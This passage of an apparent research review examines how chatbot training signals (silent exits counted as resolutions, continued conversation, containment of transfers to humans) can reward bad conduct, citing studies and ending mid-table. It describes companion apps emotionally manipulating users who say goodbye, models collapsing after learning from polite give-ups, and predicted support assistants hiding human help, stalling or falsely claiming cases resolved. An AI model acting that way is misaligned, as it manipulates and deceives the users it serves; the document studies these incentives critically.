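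Even a sensible rule for excluding some silences from the success count can encourage bad conduct if a company trains on the resulting label. Suppose the assistant could either ask which light on the router is flashing or guess that the router needs a restart. Intercom's rules count the conversation as resolved if the customer leaves after the guess, but not if they leave after the question, so training on that label would favour guessing.

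These are predictions based on the incentive, not observations of a deployed assistant. Companies also have reasons to prevent such conduct, since customers who never get help may cancel their contracts.

### Whether companies train on assumed resolutions

Intercom trains on some measure of resolution. Fergal Reid, its chief AI officer, said on the podcast Chain of Thought in 2026 that the company had built a *resolution model*, which estimates whether an answer has resolved the user's query, as a stand-in for the signal from real users. Intercom feeds the model's output into reinforcement learning, along with measures of style, such as answer length, and evaluations by other language models. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had used reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes" to train Apex, the model that now writes Fin's answers.

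These descriptions leave open whether a silent exit counts as a positive example in training. Intercom's billing definition of a resolution includes silent exits, but its engineers could have left them out of the training data or given them less weight. According to VentureBeat, the training taught the model to distinguish a resolved issue from a customer who is still frustrated, so Intercom was evidently aware of the difference. No vendor is known to train on assumed resolutions specifically.

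An assistant's resolution rate can rise without the assistant solving more problems. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), one large gaming company's rate rose overnight from 68% to 75% with the new model, Apex. An assistant that solved 50% of cases both before and after could produce the same rise if the share of customers with unsolved problems who left silently went from 36% to 50%. A real improvement is at least as plausible, since Intercom also found that Apex invented fewer facts than a leading general-purpose model. According to Fin's product page, the next version, Apex 2.0, achieved 8.6% more confirmed resolutions, a gain that silence alone cannot produce.

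### Learning from polite give-ups

The closest experimental evidence is Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026), which studied small language models that learned every night from the users they had served that day. The software that interpreted users' reactions was designed to treat silence as unclear, and the models learned nothing from unclear reactions, so the study did not directly test assumed resolution. The damage came when users gave up and said so politely, and the system made the same underlying mistake of recording this as a success.

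Most of the 127 runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 shopping requests a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts to use as training examples. At night, Kongsilp fine-tuned a small set of added weights on the new examples and some recent ones. Kongsilp also regularly tested the model on 50 requests it never trained on. Most runs lasted two weeks, and the longest lasted a year.

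When work was judged by its true outcome, the average exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the average score was 55 after one week but only 27 after two. Letting the model also see the user's words did not help. Five runs of that kind, each a year long, peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and finished at 5.

Kongsilp therefore built a separate model to class users' reactions as approval, disapproval or unclear. Its input included the request, what the user did next and what the user wrote, but never the assistant's work. The model stayed fixed during a run, so the assistant's training could not change it. Kongsilp built three versions.

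The first reader was trained on a public dataset of labelled reactions. In its test, the simulated users stayed silent a fifth of the time and otherwise used one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. The reader approved at most seven lessons per run in two weeks, yet four of the five runs ended with scores between 34 and 59. A few correct examples were enough to teach the model much of the shop's routine.

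For the second reader, a larger language model labelled the training reactions. Kongsilp also made the simulated users more lifelike by letting them complain gently, settle for a poor result or give up politely. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of the three had trained on one to three cases where a user gave up politely and the reader wrongly counted it as success.

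In one case, the user wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader scoring users' reactions gave this one the top score with 92% confidence, and the attempt became an example for the model to learn from.

The collapsed models had mostly stopped buying anything, which is what imitating attempts like the one with the loafers would teach. Before training, the model completed a purchase in 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks of lessons chosen by the true outcome, it did so in 99%, while the collapsed models did so in only 4%.

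One bad night could ruin a run because the model had few other lessons to learn from. With a reader as judge, it received at most six on the first night. Of the 20 runs with one of the three readers in the main WebShop experiments, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. None of the other 13 ended that low. Across 97 runs, Kongsilp also found that those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower after two weeks (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can only add more failures to its lessons. The first-night comparison is stronger evidence because all the runs started at about the same level.

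A single bad lesson would matter far less among millions of chats, but almost half of the training examples from B's log are failures.

### Clean lessons, but too few

The third reader scored a reaction only if it first judged it to be a clear verdict on the result, so it no longer scored "thanks for trying". When Kongsilp gave the second and third readers the same recorded reactions, the second mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, while the third mistook 1.0%. The third reader also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances compared with 70% for the second.

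After two weeks, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by the runs judged by the true outcome. The fifth had fallen to 0 after learning from a single give-up on its first night. When Kongsilp extended the runs to 60 days, the other four fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, when they did no better than models that judged themselves.

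At most 10% of the lessons in these four runs were failures, so bad lessons are unlikely to explain the decline. But the model received only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when attempts were judged by their true outcome. These runs ignored unclear reactions, and clear approval was rare, so the model learned from just 10–13% of its own good attempts.

The scarcity of lessons may not be the whole explanation. Runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons but kept their gains for two weeks, although Kongsilp did not run them for longer. An experiment that gave the model two lessons a day, chosen by the true outcome, could help settle the question.

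The third reader's success with polite give-ups should also be discounted somewhat, because Kongsilp had designed the simulated shopper and then built this reader after seeing the earlier failure. The instructions for labelling its training data included an example almost identical to the message about the loafers.

### When the customer cannot see the result

The simulated user in WebShop knew whether the purchase was right, but support customers often do not know whether the assistant has done what they asked. Kongsilp therefore also tested the third reader on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. The benchmark measures the assistant's success by checking the final state of the company's database, which the simulated customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, could not see.

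Two models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, each handled 30 airline and retail conversations a day for 30 days. Kongsilp ran each model three times using the reader's judgments and three times using the true outcomes. About 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted for training were failures (185 of 232 for the larger model and 170 of 212 for the smaller one).

The reader had measured the customers' approval correctly. In one conversation, a customer asked the assistant to cancel all their upcoming flights. The assistant did not do so, but the customer thanked it and called the result perfect. The reader scored this as full approval with 99% confidence. A better reader would have scored it the same way, because the customer sincerely believed the assistant had succeeded.

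After learning from these conversations, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% on all exam tasks and from 25% to 2% on airline tasks. When the model learned from true outcomes instead, its airline score rose from 28% to 35%.

The overall comparison is less clear. The larger model also fell from 23% to 13% across all exam tasks when it learned from true outcomes. About three-quarters of that training came from airline conversations, which may have narrowed its skills. With three runs on each side, the difference between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant. The smaller model finished at 15% with the reader as judge, slightly above its 13% with the true outcome. Kongsilp ran no comparison without training on this benchmark.

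These experiments show that training a model on failures that users thanked it for can damage the model, but they don't show how much this would damage a commercial assistant. The models were tiny by commercial standards, and Kongsilp simulated all the users. Real customers may be more or less polite, and a few examples may do less damage to a larger model.

Kongsilp's models also learned mainly by imitating accepted attempts, whereas reinforcement learning would have searched for whatever won the judge's approval. In WebShop, under every judge except the true outcome, the model also got a second try after an attempt judged bad and was trained on the improvements. This may explain part of the difference between judges. Reinforcement learning could do more harm than imitation, because the model might discover new ways to make customers say thanks or leave quietly. It could also do less, because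 it can penalise failures that customers complain about, whereas imitation only leaves them out of the training data.

### Requiring a goodbye

A company could instead count a conversation as successful only if the user ends it explicitly. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, tried this with a small robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. They defined *conversation closure* as an explicit farewell, thanks or both. A visitor who walked away without a word counted as a failure, whereas an assumed resolution would have counted as a success.

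The robot could speak slowly, at normal speed or fast, and either concisely or in detail, which gave it six styles. *Thompson sampling* chose the style for each conversation. This method uses a Beta(α, β) distribution to represent the uncertainty about each style's success rate, and adds 1 to α after a success or to β after a failure. Before each conversation, it draws a random value from every style's distribution and picks the style with the highest value. It picks styles that work well more often, but still sometimes tries those whose success rates are uncertain.

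Song and colleagues compared closure with visitors' ratings, counting a 6 or 7 out of 7 as a success, and with whether the conversation continued. The ratings and closure tests each covered 480 conversations. The robot used the normal-speed detailed style half the time when ratings were the reward, but only 22% of the time when closure was. With closure as the reward, it most often chose the normal-speed concise style, at 31%. The slow detailed and fast detailed styles never led to closure. Song and colleagues suggest that long answers prolong a conversation and prevent a simple ending.

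Those two zeros come from only nine and eight conversations. Thompson sampling soon makes little use of a style that starts badly, so early bad luck can go uncorrected. In another test, which used all six styles about equally, slow detailed speech achieved closure in 29% of 72 conversations and fast detailed speech in 47% of 74. That test ran mainly on holidays, when the visitors were different, and Song and colleagues do not consider it a fair comparison. Even so, its results make a true rate near zero hard to believe. Song and colleagues also tested each reward only once, so chance and differences between visitors may explain part of the change in style.

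If a visit counts as a success only when the visitor says goodbye, the robot is no longer rewarded for driving people away without a word, but it also scores lower when a visitor gets good directions and hurries off to the shop without saying goodbye.

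## When a user's departure is counted as failure

People open social chatbots and companion apps to talk, so the companies that run them usually treat another message as a sign that the last reply was good and an exit as a sign that it was bad.

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early version of this rule at Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They labelled a reply 1 if the user sent at least K messages after it, and 0 if not. When K is 1, every reply except the last is labelled 1.

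If users answer each reply with probability c, the average conversation contains 1/(1 − c) replies. A small increase in c, from 0.90 to 0.92, therefore lengthens the average conversation by a quarter, from 10 replies to 12.5.

### What the label rewards

A continuation label does not record why a user left. Suppose a user asks a companion app for help with an apology to their sister. If the chatbot writes the whole apology and the user leaves to send it, the reply scores 0. If the chatbot offers one line at a time and asks whether to go on, its replies score several 1s before the final 0, and the user gets the same apology more slowly. The extra 1s come from the instalments rather than the delay. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

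Ending every reply with an open question also raises the score, because people tend to answer questions, even pointless ones. A cliffhanger raises it by withholding something the user wants to know. An insult or an outrageous opinion may prompt a response too, and any response scores 1, whether angry or delighted.

The incentive is especially awkward when the user says goodbye. The reply "goodbye, take care" will probably score 0, while one that makes the user feel guilty or curious enough to write again will score higher.

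### Training on BlenderBot's conversations

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several rewards of this kind on public conversations with BlenderBot, a research chatbot from Meta. The data contained 3.1 million BlenderBot replies from August 2022 to January 2023. The labels were based on what the user did next. One recorded whether the user replied at all, and two others recorded whether the user's reply had at least 5 words or at least 20. Three more required at least 5 words and a tone that existing software classified as joyful, positive or not negative, respectively.

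For each label, the researchers trained a model to predict it from the conversation so far. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies to each message, and the trained model selected the one with the highest predicted score. Panels of five crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The language model GPT-3.5 classified the replies by traits such as unfriendliness, and its classifications matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

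In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| How the reply was chosen | Lead (points) | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot's ordinary reply | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most probable of the 20 candidates | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User will reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
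| User will write 5 or more words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| User will write 20 or more words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 or more words, not negative | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 or more words, positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 or more words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Rewarding any reply produced the most controversial messages, and the crowdworkers liked the results no better than BlenderBot's ordinary replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that these messages may provoke the user into answering again. The rewards for a pleasant answer made controversial and unfriendly messages less common. Using the 20-word label produced the replies that crowdworkers liked best and left controversy unchanged, but those replies were also among the most unfriendly.

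The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which would fit a sample of 200 replies per row. At that size, the gap between 24.5% and 8.5% for controversial replies is much too large to be chance. The rise from 17% to 24.5% is borderline, and the changes in unfriendliness from BlenderBot's usual 9% could easily be chance. The choice of signal clearly matters, but there is weaker evidence that rewarding continued conversation makes a chatbot nastier than it was before.

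The user signals also explain only part of the increase in questions. Picking the most probable candidate, without any user signal, had already raised the share of information-seeking replies from 32.5% to 43%. However, off-topic questions rose from 3% of ordinary replies to 8% under three of the labels, and Pang and colleagues think slightly irrelevant questions may be a way of keeping the user engaged.

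Rewarding joyful answers has its own drawback. Pang and colleagues point out that avoiding controversy may prevent discussion of serious matters, such as social injustice or a user's bad day. They did not test the new versions with users, so the experiment does not show whether the provocative replies would have kept anyone talking.

### Longer conversations and return visits

Chai tested its reward on live users. Irvine and colleagues had a reward model choose the best of four candidate replies from GPT-J, a small language model. Conversations were 51% longer with a reward model trained on 12 million examples of the continuation label than without one. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, with no sign of levelling off.

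Longer conversations did not reliably bring users back. In a separate month-long test, Irvine and colleagues compared the continuation label with a second label, which was 1 if the user did not press the button that requests a different reply. They measured the change in conversation length and in *retention*, here the share of new users active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

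| Reward | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The continuation label lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is roughly twice the combined margin, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Because retention still rose under the continuation label, the test gives no reason to think that the label drove users away. It does suggest that a company could make conversations considerably longer and still gain fewer loyal users than it would with another reward.

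Data from Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, show a similar pattern. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the 10% of users with the longest sessions returned less often, and that the most frequent visitors had shorter sessions. This is only a correlation. People who have long sessions may differ from people who visit often, regardless of what the chatbot does.

In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Chai's researchers nevertheless went on to define engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. They reasoned that retention may not match what they care about, and that good conversations keep people for longer.

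### Meta's signal models

Nie and colleagues at Meta, where the continuation label counts a reply within ten minutes, judged each new version by the *breadth* and *depth* of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who were active at all. The best versions raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%.

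Depth alone can mislead, because a version that drives away light users raises the average among those who remain. Breadth would normally fall in that case, but in Meta's successful versions both measures usually rose. Version 11, for example, raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

These tests show that Meta made its chatbots more engaging, but not that the continuation signal was responsible. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons. Meta also let the chatbots generate pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%. A later version that sent pictures unprompted, along with other improvements, added 2.1%. In a separate comparison, training on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%.

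At first the user signals looked promising as rewards. In a small study, the models that predicted continuation and thumbs-up largely agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues concluded that four biases made models of this kind unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but give one to the concrete answer that follows. The model learns to prefer a wordy answer to a useful question.
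- **Ending bias.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up as they leave, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the model learns to favour flattery.
- **Uneven ratios.** The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict the label from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
- **Confounding context.** The model gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns and too little to the latest reply.

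Two of these biases concern the thumbs-up and would probably be reversed for continuation. Users usually answer a clarifying question, so a continuation model should score it higher. A friendly "good night" usually ends the chat, so it should get a lower score. The biases from conversation type and earlier turns could affect both signals. A policy trained on such a score might learn to steer any conversation towards whichever type scores highest.

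Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Nie and colleagues used the signals only to rank candidate responses for fine-tuning. This limits how far the signals can push the assistant, because the ranking can only choose among replies that existing models write. Some pressure remains, since each new version learns from the highest-ranked replies.

Meta also tracked whether replies were preachy, repetitive or needlessly unhelpful, and most of these measures improved. But they all describe the chatbot's messages, and Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' welfare, such as whether people felt less lonely, lost sleep or wished they had stopped sooner. A seven-day test could hardly have detected slow changes in welfare anyway. The 19.4% gain in depth could therefore reflect better entertainment, more time that users regret, or both.

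### How companion apps answer a goodbye

A user's goodbye is a good place to look for a conflict between what the user wants and what the measure rewards, because the user has just said they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined three sets of chatbot logs and found that between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

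They then had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent one of a fixed set of goodbyes, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's answer. They collected 200 answers from each app, 1,200 in all.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of the answers were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' criteria. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, was designed for mental wellness and gave no such answers. About a third of the manipulative answers suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 13% used language of restraint, such as a character grabbing the user by the arm.

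De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

After the neutral farewell, participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. The most effective alternative was the hook "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people for 98 seconds and drew 3.6 messages. These effects were 1.02 standard deviations between participants for time and 1.31 for messages, which are large by the usual standards of psychology. The least effective alternative, a plea that began "I exist solely for you", still kept people for 42 seconds and drew 0.93 messages, with effects of 0.38 and 0.43.

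People did not seem to stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a second experiment, with 1,160 participants, the hook raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale after a fifteen-minute chat, but participants expected to enjoy continuing about equally with the hook (57) and without it (58). The hook worked about as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after a chatbot answered their goodbye with a manipulative message. In about three-quarters of them, the user said again that they were leaving. Many users were just being polite, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. A training label that rewards continued conversation would count all of these messages as successes for the chatbot.

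These effects are easy to exaggerate. The natural reply to the hook is "what is it?", so some of the extra messages are one ordinary exchange. Ratios also look enormous when people in the neutral group sent almost nothing. Participants typically stayed about a minute longer, in a single paid session with a chatbot that was new to them. The experiments did not follow anyone through months of such goodbyes.

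The hook, the tactic that held people longest, provoked no detectable backlash. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral farewell, 74 for the message about grabbing the user's arm and 43 for the hook. In an interview with Karpas for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas called tactics that people fail to notice "particularly pernicious".

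The audit doesn't show that training on engagement made the apps behave as they did. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open, mentioning optimisation, developers' prompts and side effects of fine-tuning as possibilities. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, whose creators may have wanted them to be clingy. A model trained on many novels can also write a tearful parting without being rewarded for it.

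Chai had published its use of continuation as a reward two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative answers among the five apps that gave any. Its system may have changed in those two years, and five apps are too few for a reliable comparison, but the ranking does not support a simple link between rewarding continuation and manipulative answers.

The experiments suggest that a model trained on such conversations to predict whether users continue would score the hook above the plain goodbye, and that reinforcement learning on that score would make hooks more common. To confirm this effect, researchers would need to train the same chatbot with and without the reward and compare how the two versions say goodbye.

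### Whether people want what keeps them

The case for measuring engagement is stronger than these examples might suggest. Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot is meant to entertain, and that people who find its replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. On this view, measuring engagement respects users' own choices. The alternative is to pay outsiders to judge how entertaining the chatbot is for users, which is expensive and subjective.

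Some evidence supports counting a user's departure as failure. When crowdworkers compared BlenderBot's replies, they preferred those chosen to draw long answers by the largest margin. Meta's continuation model gave higher scores to the versions its annotators judged better. De Freitas and colleagues also cite their own earlier finding that companion apps reduce loneliness, so people can benefit from the time they spend with them.

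Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that what people do can differ from what they want on reflection. A party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may love them, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who watches only the bowl will refill it in either case. The company in their model wants to make users happy and is misled by what they do, so the argument does not depend on greed.

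The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and treats the deliberate self's preferences as the real ones. The user consumes a series of items, which could be videos or a chatbot's replies. While still interested, the deliberate self gains an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the deliberate self remains interested with probability q. Each item also has an independent probability p of triggering the impulse to take one more. The impulsive self acts first, so the user can leave only when there is no impulse to continue.

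A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, until the deliberate self has had enough. The second lasts for a further p/(1 − p) items, during which the user gains nothing and still gives up W each time. The expected length T and net benefit S of a session are

- T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),
- S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If p is zero, raising q makes sessions longer and users better off, so engagement is a sound guide. Engagement is no longer a sound guide when p can change. The invented figures below use v = 2 and W = 1.

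| Version of the product | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Impulse is stronger | 0.90 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

Both changes double the length of a session. One also doubles the benefit to the user while the other reduces it to zero, but an A/B test of session length would score them equally. If p went any higher, the deliberate self would expect a loss and stop opening the app, so engagement would drop from 20 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can vary only p, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

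They do not conclude that every appeal to the impulsive self is harmful, because a change that makes items more compelling may also make them more valuable. Engagement and benefit can then rise together at first, until benefit starts to fall while engagement keeps rising. An over-optimisation curve has the same shape, but here the reward model could predict behaviour perfectly, and the gap is between that behaviour and the user's considered preferences.

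The model also gives a reason to prefer return visits to session length. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so a return suggests the user expects to gain something. That would fit Chai's result, where the reward that lengthened conversations the most was not the one that brought the most people back. But a return shows only that the expected benefit is above zero, not how large it is. And if people open an app out of habit, the impulsive self may be making that decision too.

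Whether the model describes a particular chatbot depends on p, which can't be determined from session length. The goodbye experiments provide some direct evidence that what people do can differ from what they want, because people kept writing while repeating that they wanted to go. But this evidence covers only the minute or two after a farewell, and users may well value the hours of conversation before it.

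### What companies say about time spent

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects time spent as a goal for ChatGPT. It says it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

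OpenAI repeated the pledge when it opened ChatGPT to advertising in 2026. PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* quotes OpenAI executive Fidji Simo as saying that the company "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts user trust ahead of revenue. At Meta, by contrast, Nie and colleagues openly pursue engagement with the company's character chatbots.

Advertising makes OpenAI's pledge harder to keep, since longer use gives the company more chances to show advertisements. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* announces plans to enter more markets and add new advertising formats. The marketing magazine Communicate reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has questioned in the *New York Times* whether the company's advertising principles will last. Outsiders cannot tell from the product alone whether OpenAI is keeping its pledge, though none of this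 shows that the company has broken it.

A company could also keep a pledge about time spent and still select for replies that retain users, because a release can score better on return visits even if every visit is short. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that developers who choose releases by A/B test will implicitly optimise for retention. It proposes measuring whether models try to keep users by means other than helping them.

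## When transfer to a human is counted as failure

A companion app's owner wants users to stay, but a support company mostly wants them to finish without needing an employee. Suppose the broadband customer restarts the router twice, sees no green light and writes "can I talk to someone?". Passing the chat to an employee lowers the company's containment rate, the share of chats that end without a transfer, while suggesting a third restart raises it if the customer gives up. Training on containment therefore penalises the transfer, even if nothing else would have helped.

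### Why companies aim for containment

A transfer uses an employee's time. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied customer service at Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. In 2024 Taobao had about 38,000 service workers and handled up to a million chats a day during big promotions. They found that the average chat took about four minutes of a worker's active attention. If an assistant can settle some of those chats correctly, customers get answers sooner and workers have more time for difficult cases.

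Containment is also easy to count because software logs every transfer as it happens. A wrong answer, however, may be discovered only days later in another department, or never.

Vendors that charge for each resolution, as Intercom does, have an interest in containment too.

### When an assistant should escalate

An assistant with an answer ready can act on it or transfer the customer to a human. DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model this choice with three quantities: the probability p that the answer is right, the cost c_w of acting on a wrong answer, and the labour cost c_l of a transfer. Acting on a right answer costs nothing. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p)c_w, and the assistant should escalate when

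(1 − p)c_w > c_l, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 10 and a transfer costs 1, counting the customer's losses as well as the company's. The assistant should then escalate when it is less than 90% likely to be right. At 95%, the expected cost of answering is 0.5, so it should answer. At 85%, the expected cost is 1.5, so it should escalate, even though its answer would usually be right.

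The formula assumes that the human always gets the case right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops this assumption for a similar problem, in which a small language model can hand its work to a stronger one. If the stronger model succeeds with probability q, the threshold for a finished answer is q − c_l/c_w. For the support desk, the threshold is 0.85 if employees get 95% of transferred cases right. If they are not allowed to issue refunds and can solve only half the cases, it is 0.4. Transferring few cases may then be the best available policy, but only because the human service is so poor.

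### How missing errors move the threshold

Training can only use the costs that the company records. Suppose the company observes a fraction v of the assistant's errors and adds a bonus b for every contained conversation. The recorded cost of acting is then v(1 − p)c_w − b on average, and the assistant does best by escalating when

p < 1 − (c_l + b)/(v × c_w).

With every error observed and no bonus, the threshold is 0.9, as before. If the company observes only one error in five, an error that costs 10 appears to cost 2 on average, and the threshold drops to 0.5. Adding a containment bonus of 1 raises the assistant's cost of a transfer to 2, made up of the labour and the lost bonus. This equals the apparent cost of an error, so the threshold falls to zero and the assistant gains nothing by escalating, even when its answer is certain to be wrong.

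The bonus does much less damage when the company observes every error, since it lowers the threshold only to 0.8. But if the company observes only one error in ten, the threshold is zero even without a bonus.

The table compares four policies over a thousand conversations, assuming for simplicity that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the company observes one error in five.

| When the assistant escalates | Transfers | Wrong answers | True cost | Recorded cost | Recorded cost minus bonuses |
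|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| When p is below 0.9 | 900 | 5 | 950 | 910 | 810 |
| When p is below 0.5 | 500 | 125 | 1,750 | 750 | 250 |
| Never | 0 | 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

If training moves the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, the recorded cost falls by 160 while the true cost rises by 800. With the bonus, the assistant that never escalates scores best, although its true cost is more than five times that of the best policy.

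The same error can make an assistant overconfident. An assistant that learns its success rate from this log will count four-fifths of its wrong answers as right, so when its true chance of being right is 50%, it will estimate 90%. Even if it applies the correct threshold of 90%, it will escalate only when its true chance is below 50%. DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in an assistant's estimates raises expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Telling the assistant to be more careful does not correct a success rate learned from incomplete records.

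The share of errors the company observes also depends on what the assistant does. In the earlier comparison of two assistants, nine in ten customers whose problems assistant B didn't solve left silently. If the company learned of B's failures only from the other tenth, B would already be at the point where escalation is never worthwhile. An audit of contained conversations would raise the share of errors observed.

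Some kinds of request are much riskier to contain than others. In *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, chatbot users got returns and cancellations resolved 58% of the time, but billing disputes only 17%. If an assistant had those chances of success and the costs were 10 and 1, it should transfer both kinds of request. With a threshold of 0.5 it would keep the returns and cancellations, and with the containment bonus it would keep the billing disputes too. The survey predates current assistants, and an average is a poor guide to any one case.

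A company can also make the opposite mistake of penalising errors but not transfers. The threshold then becomes 1, and the assistant escalates everything it isn't certain about. This could happen if the training data gave a wrong answer a score of −1 and left out any conversation that ended in a transfer. Customers would queue for help with simple requests that the assistant could have handled.

In the table, transferring every conversation costs only slightly more than the best policy, because the assistant is unreliable in most of them. If p were 0.95 in every conversation, answering them all would cost 500 and transferring them all would cost 1,000.

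### Conduct that a containment reward favours

A lower threshold makes the assistant attempt more cases itself. Training on containment could also teach it to prevent transfers that customers want. No known published experiment has trained an assistant on containment and tested whether it does this, so most of what follows is predicted from the incentive.

The assistant could hide the route to a human by never mentioning that employees are available, or by answering a request for the phone number with a link to a help page. Customers have met automated systems with no usable way out. In a public comment on New York City's proposed rules, one person described spending more than four minutes with a pharmacy's AI phone system just to leave a message, and said that a voicemail inbox would be enough. But the pharmacy's system may be like this because of how someone designed it. It remains a prediction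 that a model rewarded for containment would learn to hide the route.

Repeatedly asking for clarification delays the transfer and wears the customer down. Developers have documented a similar behaviour in Cursor's coding assistant, which learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, though its reward had nothing to do with keeping users from reaching a human. Customer support assistants could learn to delay transfers in this way, but that is a prediction.

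An assistant could also discourage customers from asking for a human, for example by writing that the queue is long and that it can probably fix the problem faster. This too is only a prediction for a trained support assistant. It would be hard to detect from a single chat, because the same message can be honest and useful if the queue really is long. Evidence would have to come from many chats, which might show that the assistant overstated the wait or gave the warning mostly to customers whose problems it could not solve.

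Finally, the assistant could close hard cases without resolving them, for example by falsely saying it has dealt with them. Hard cases produce many of the transfers, so ending them early would raise the containment rate most. No one has documented a model that learned to do this from a containment reward either.

### How readily models escalate

Even without a containment reward, language models differ greatly in when they escalate. DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each model made a prediction, then received it back and chose whether to implement it or escalate. Most prompts also stated how accurate a simple rule had been in similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received a loan.

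Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose. DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This accuracy is the model's *implicit threshold*, and a model with a higher threshold escalates more. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio for which that threshold would be right, calculated as 1/(1 − threshold).

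| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost ÷ transfer cost |
|---|---|---|
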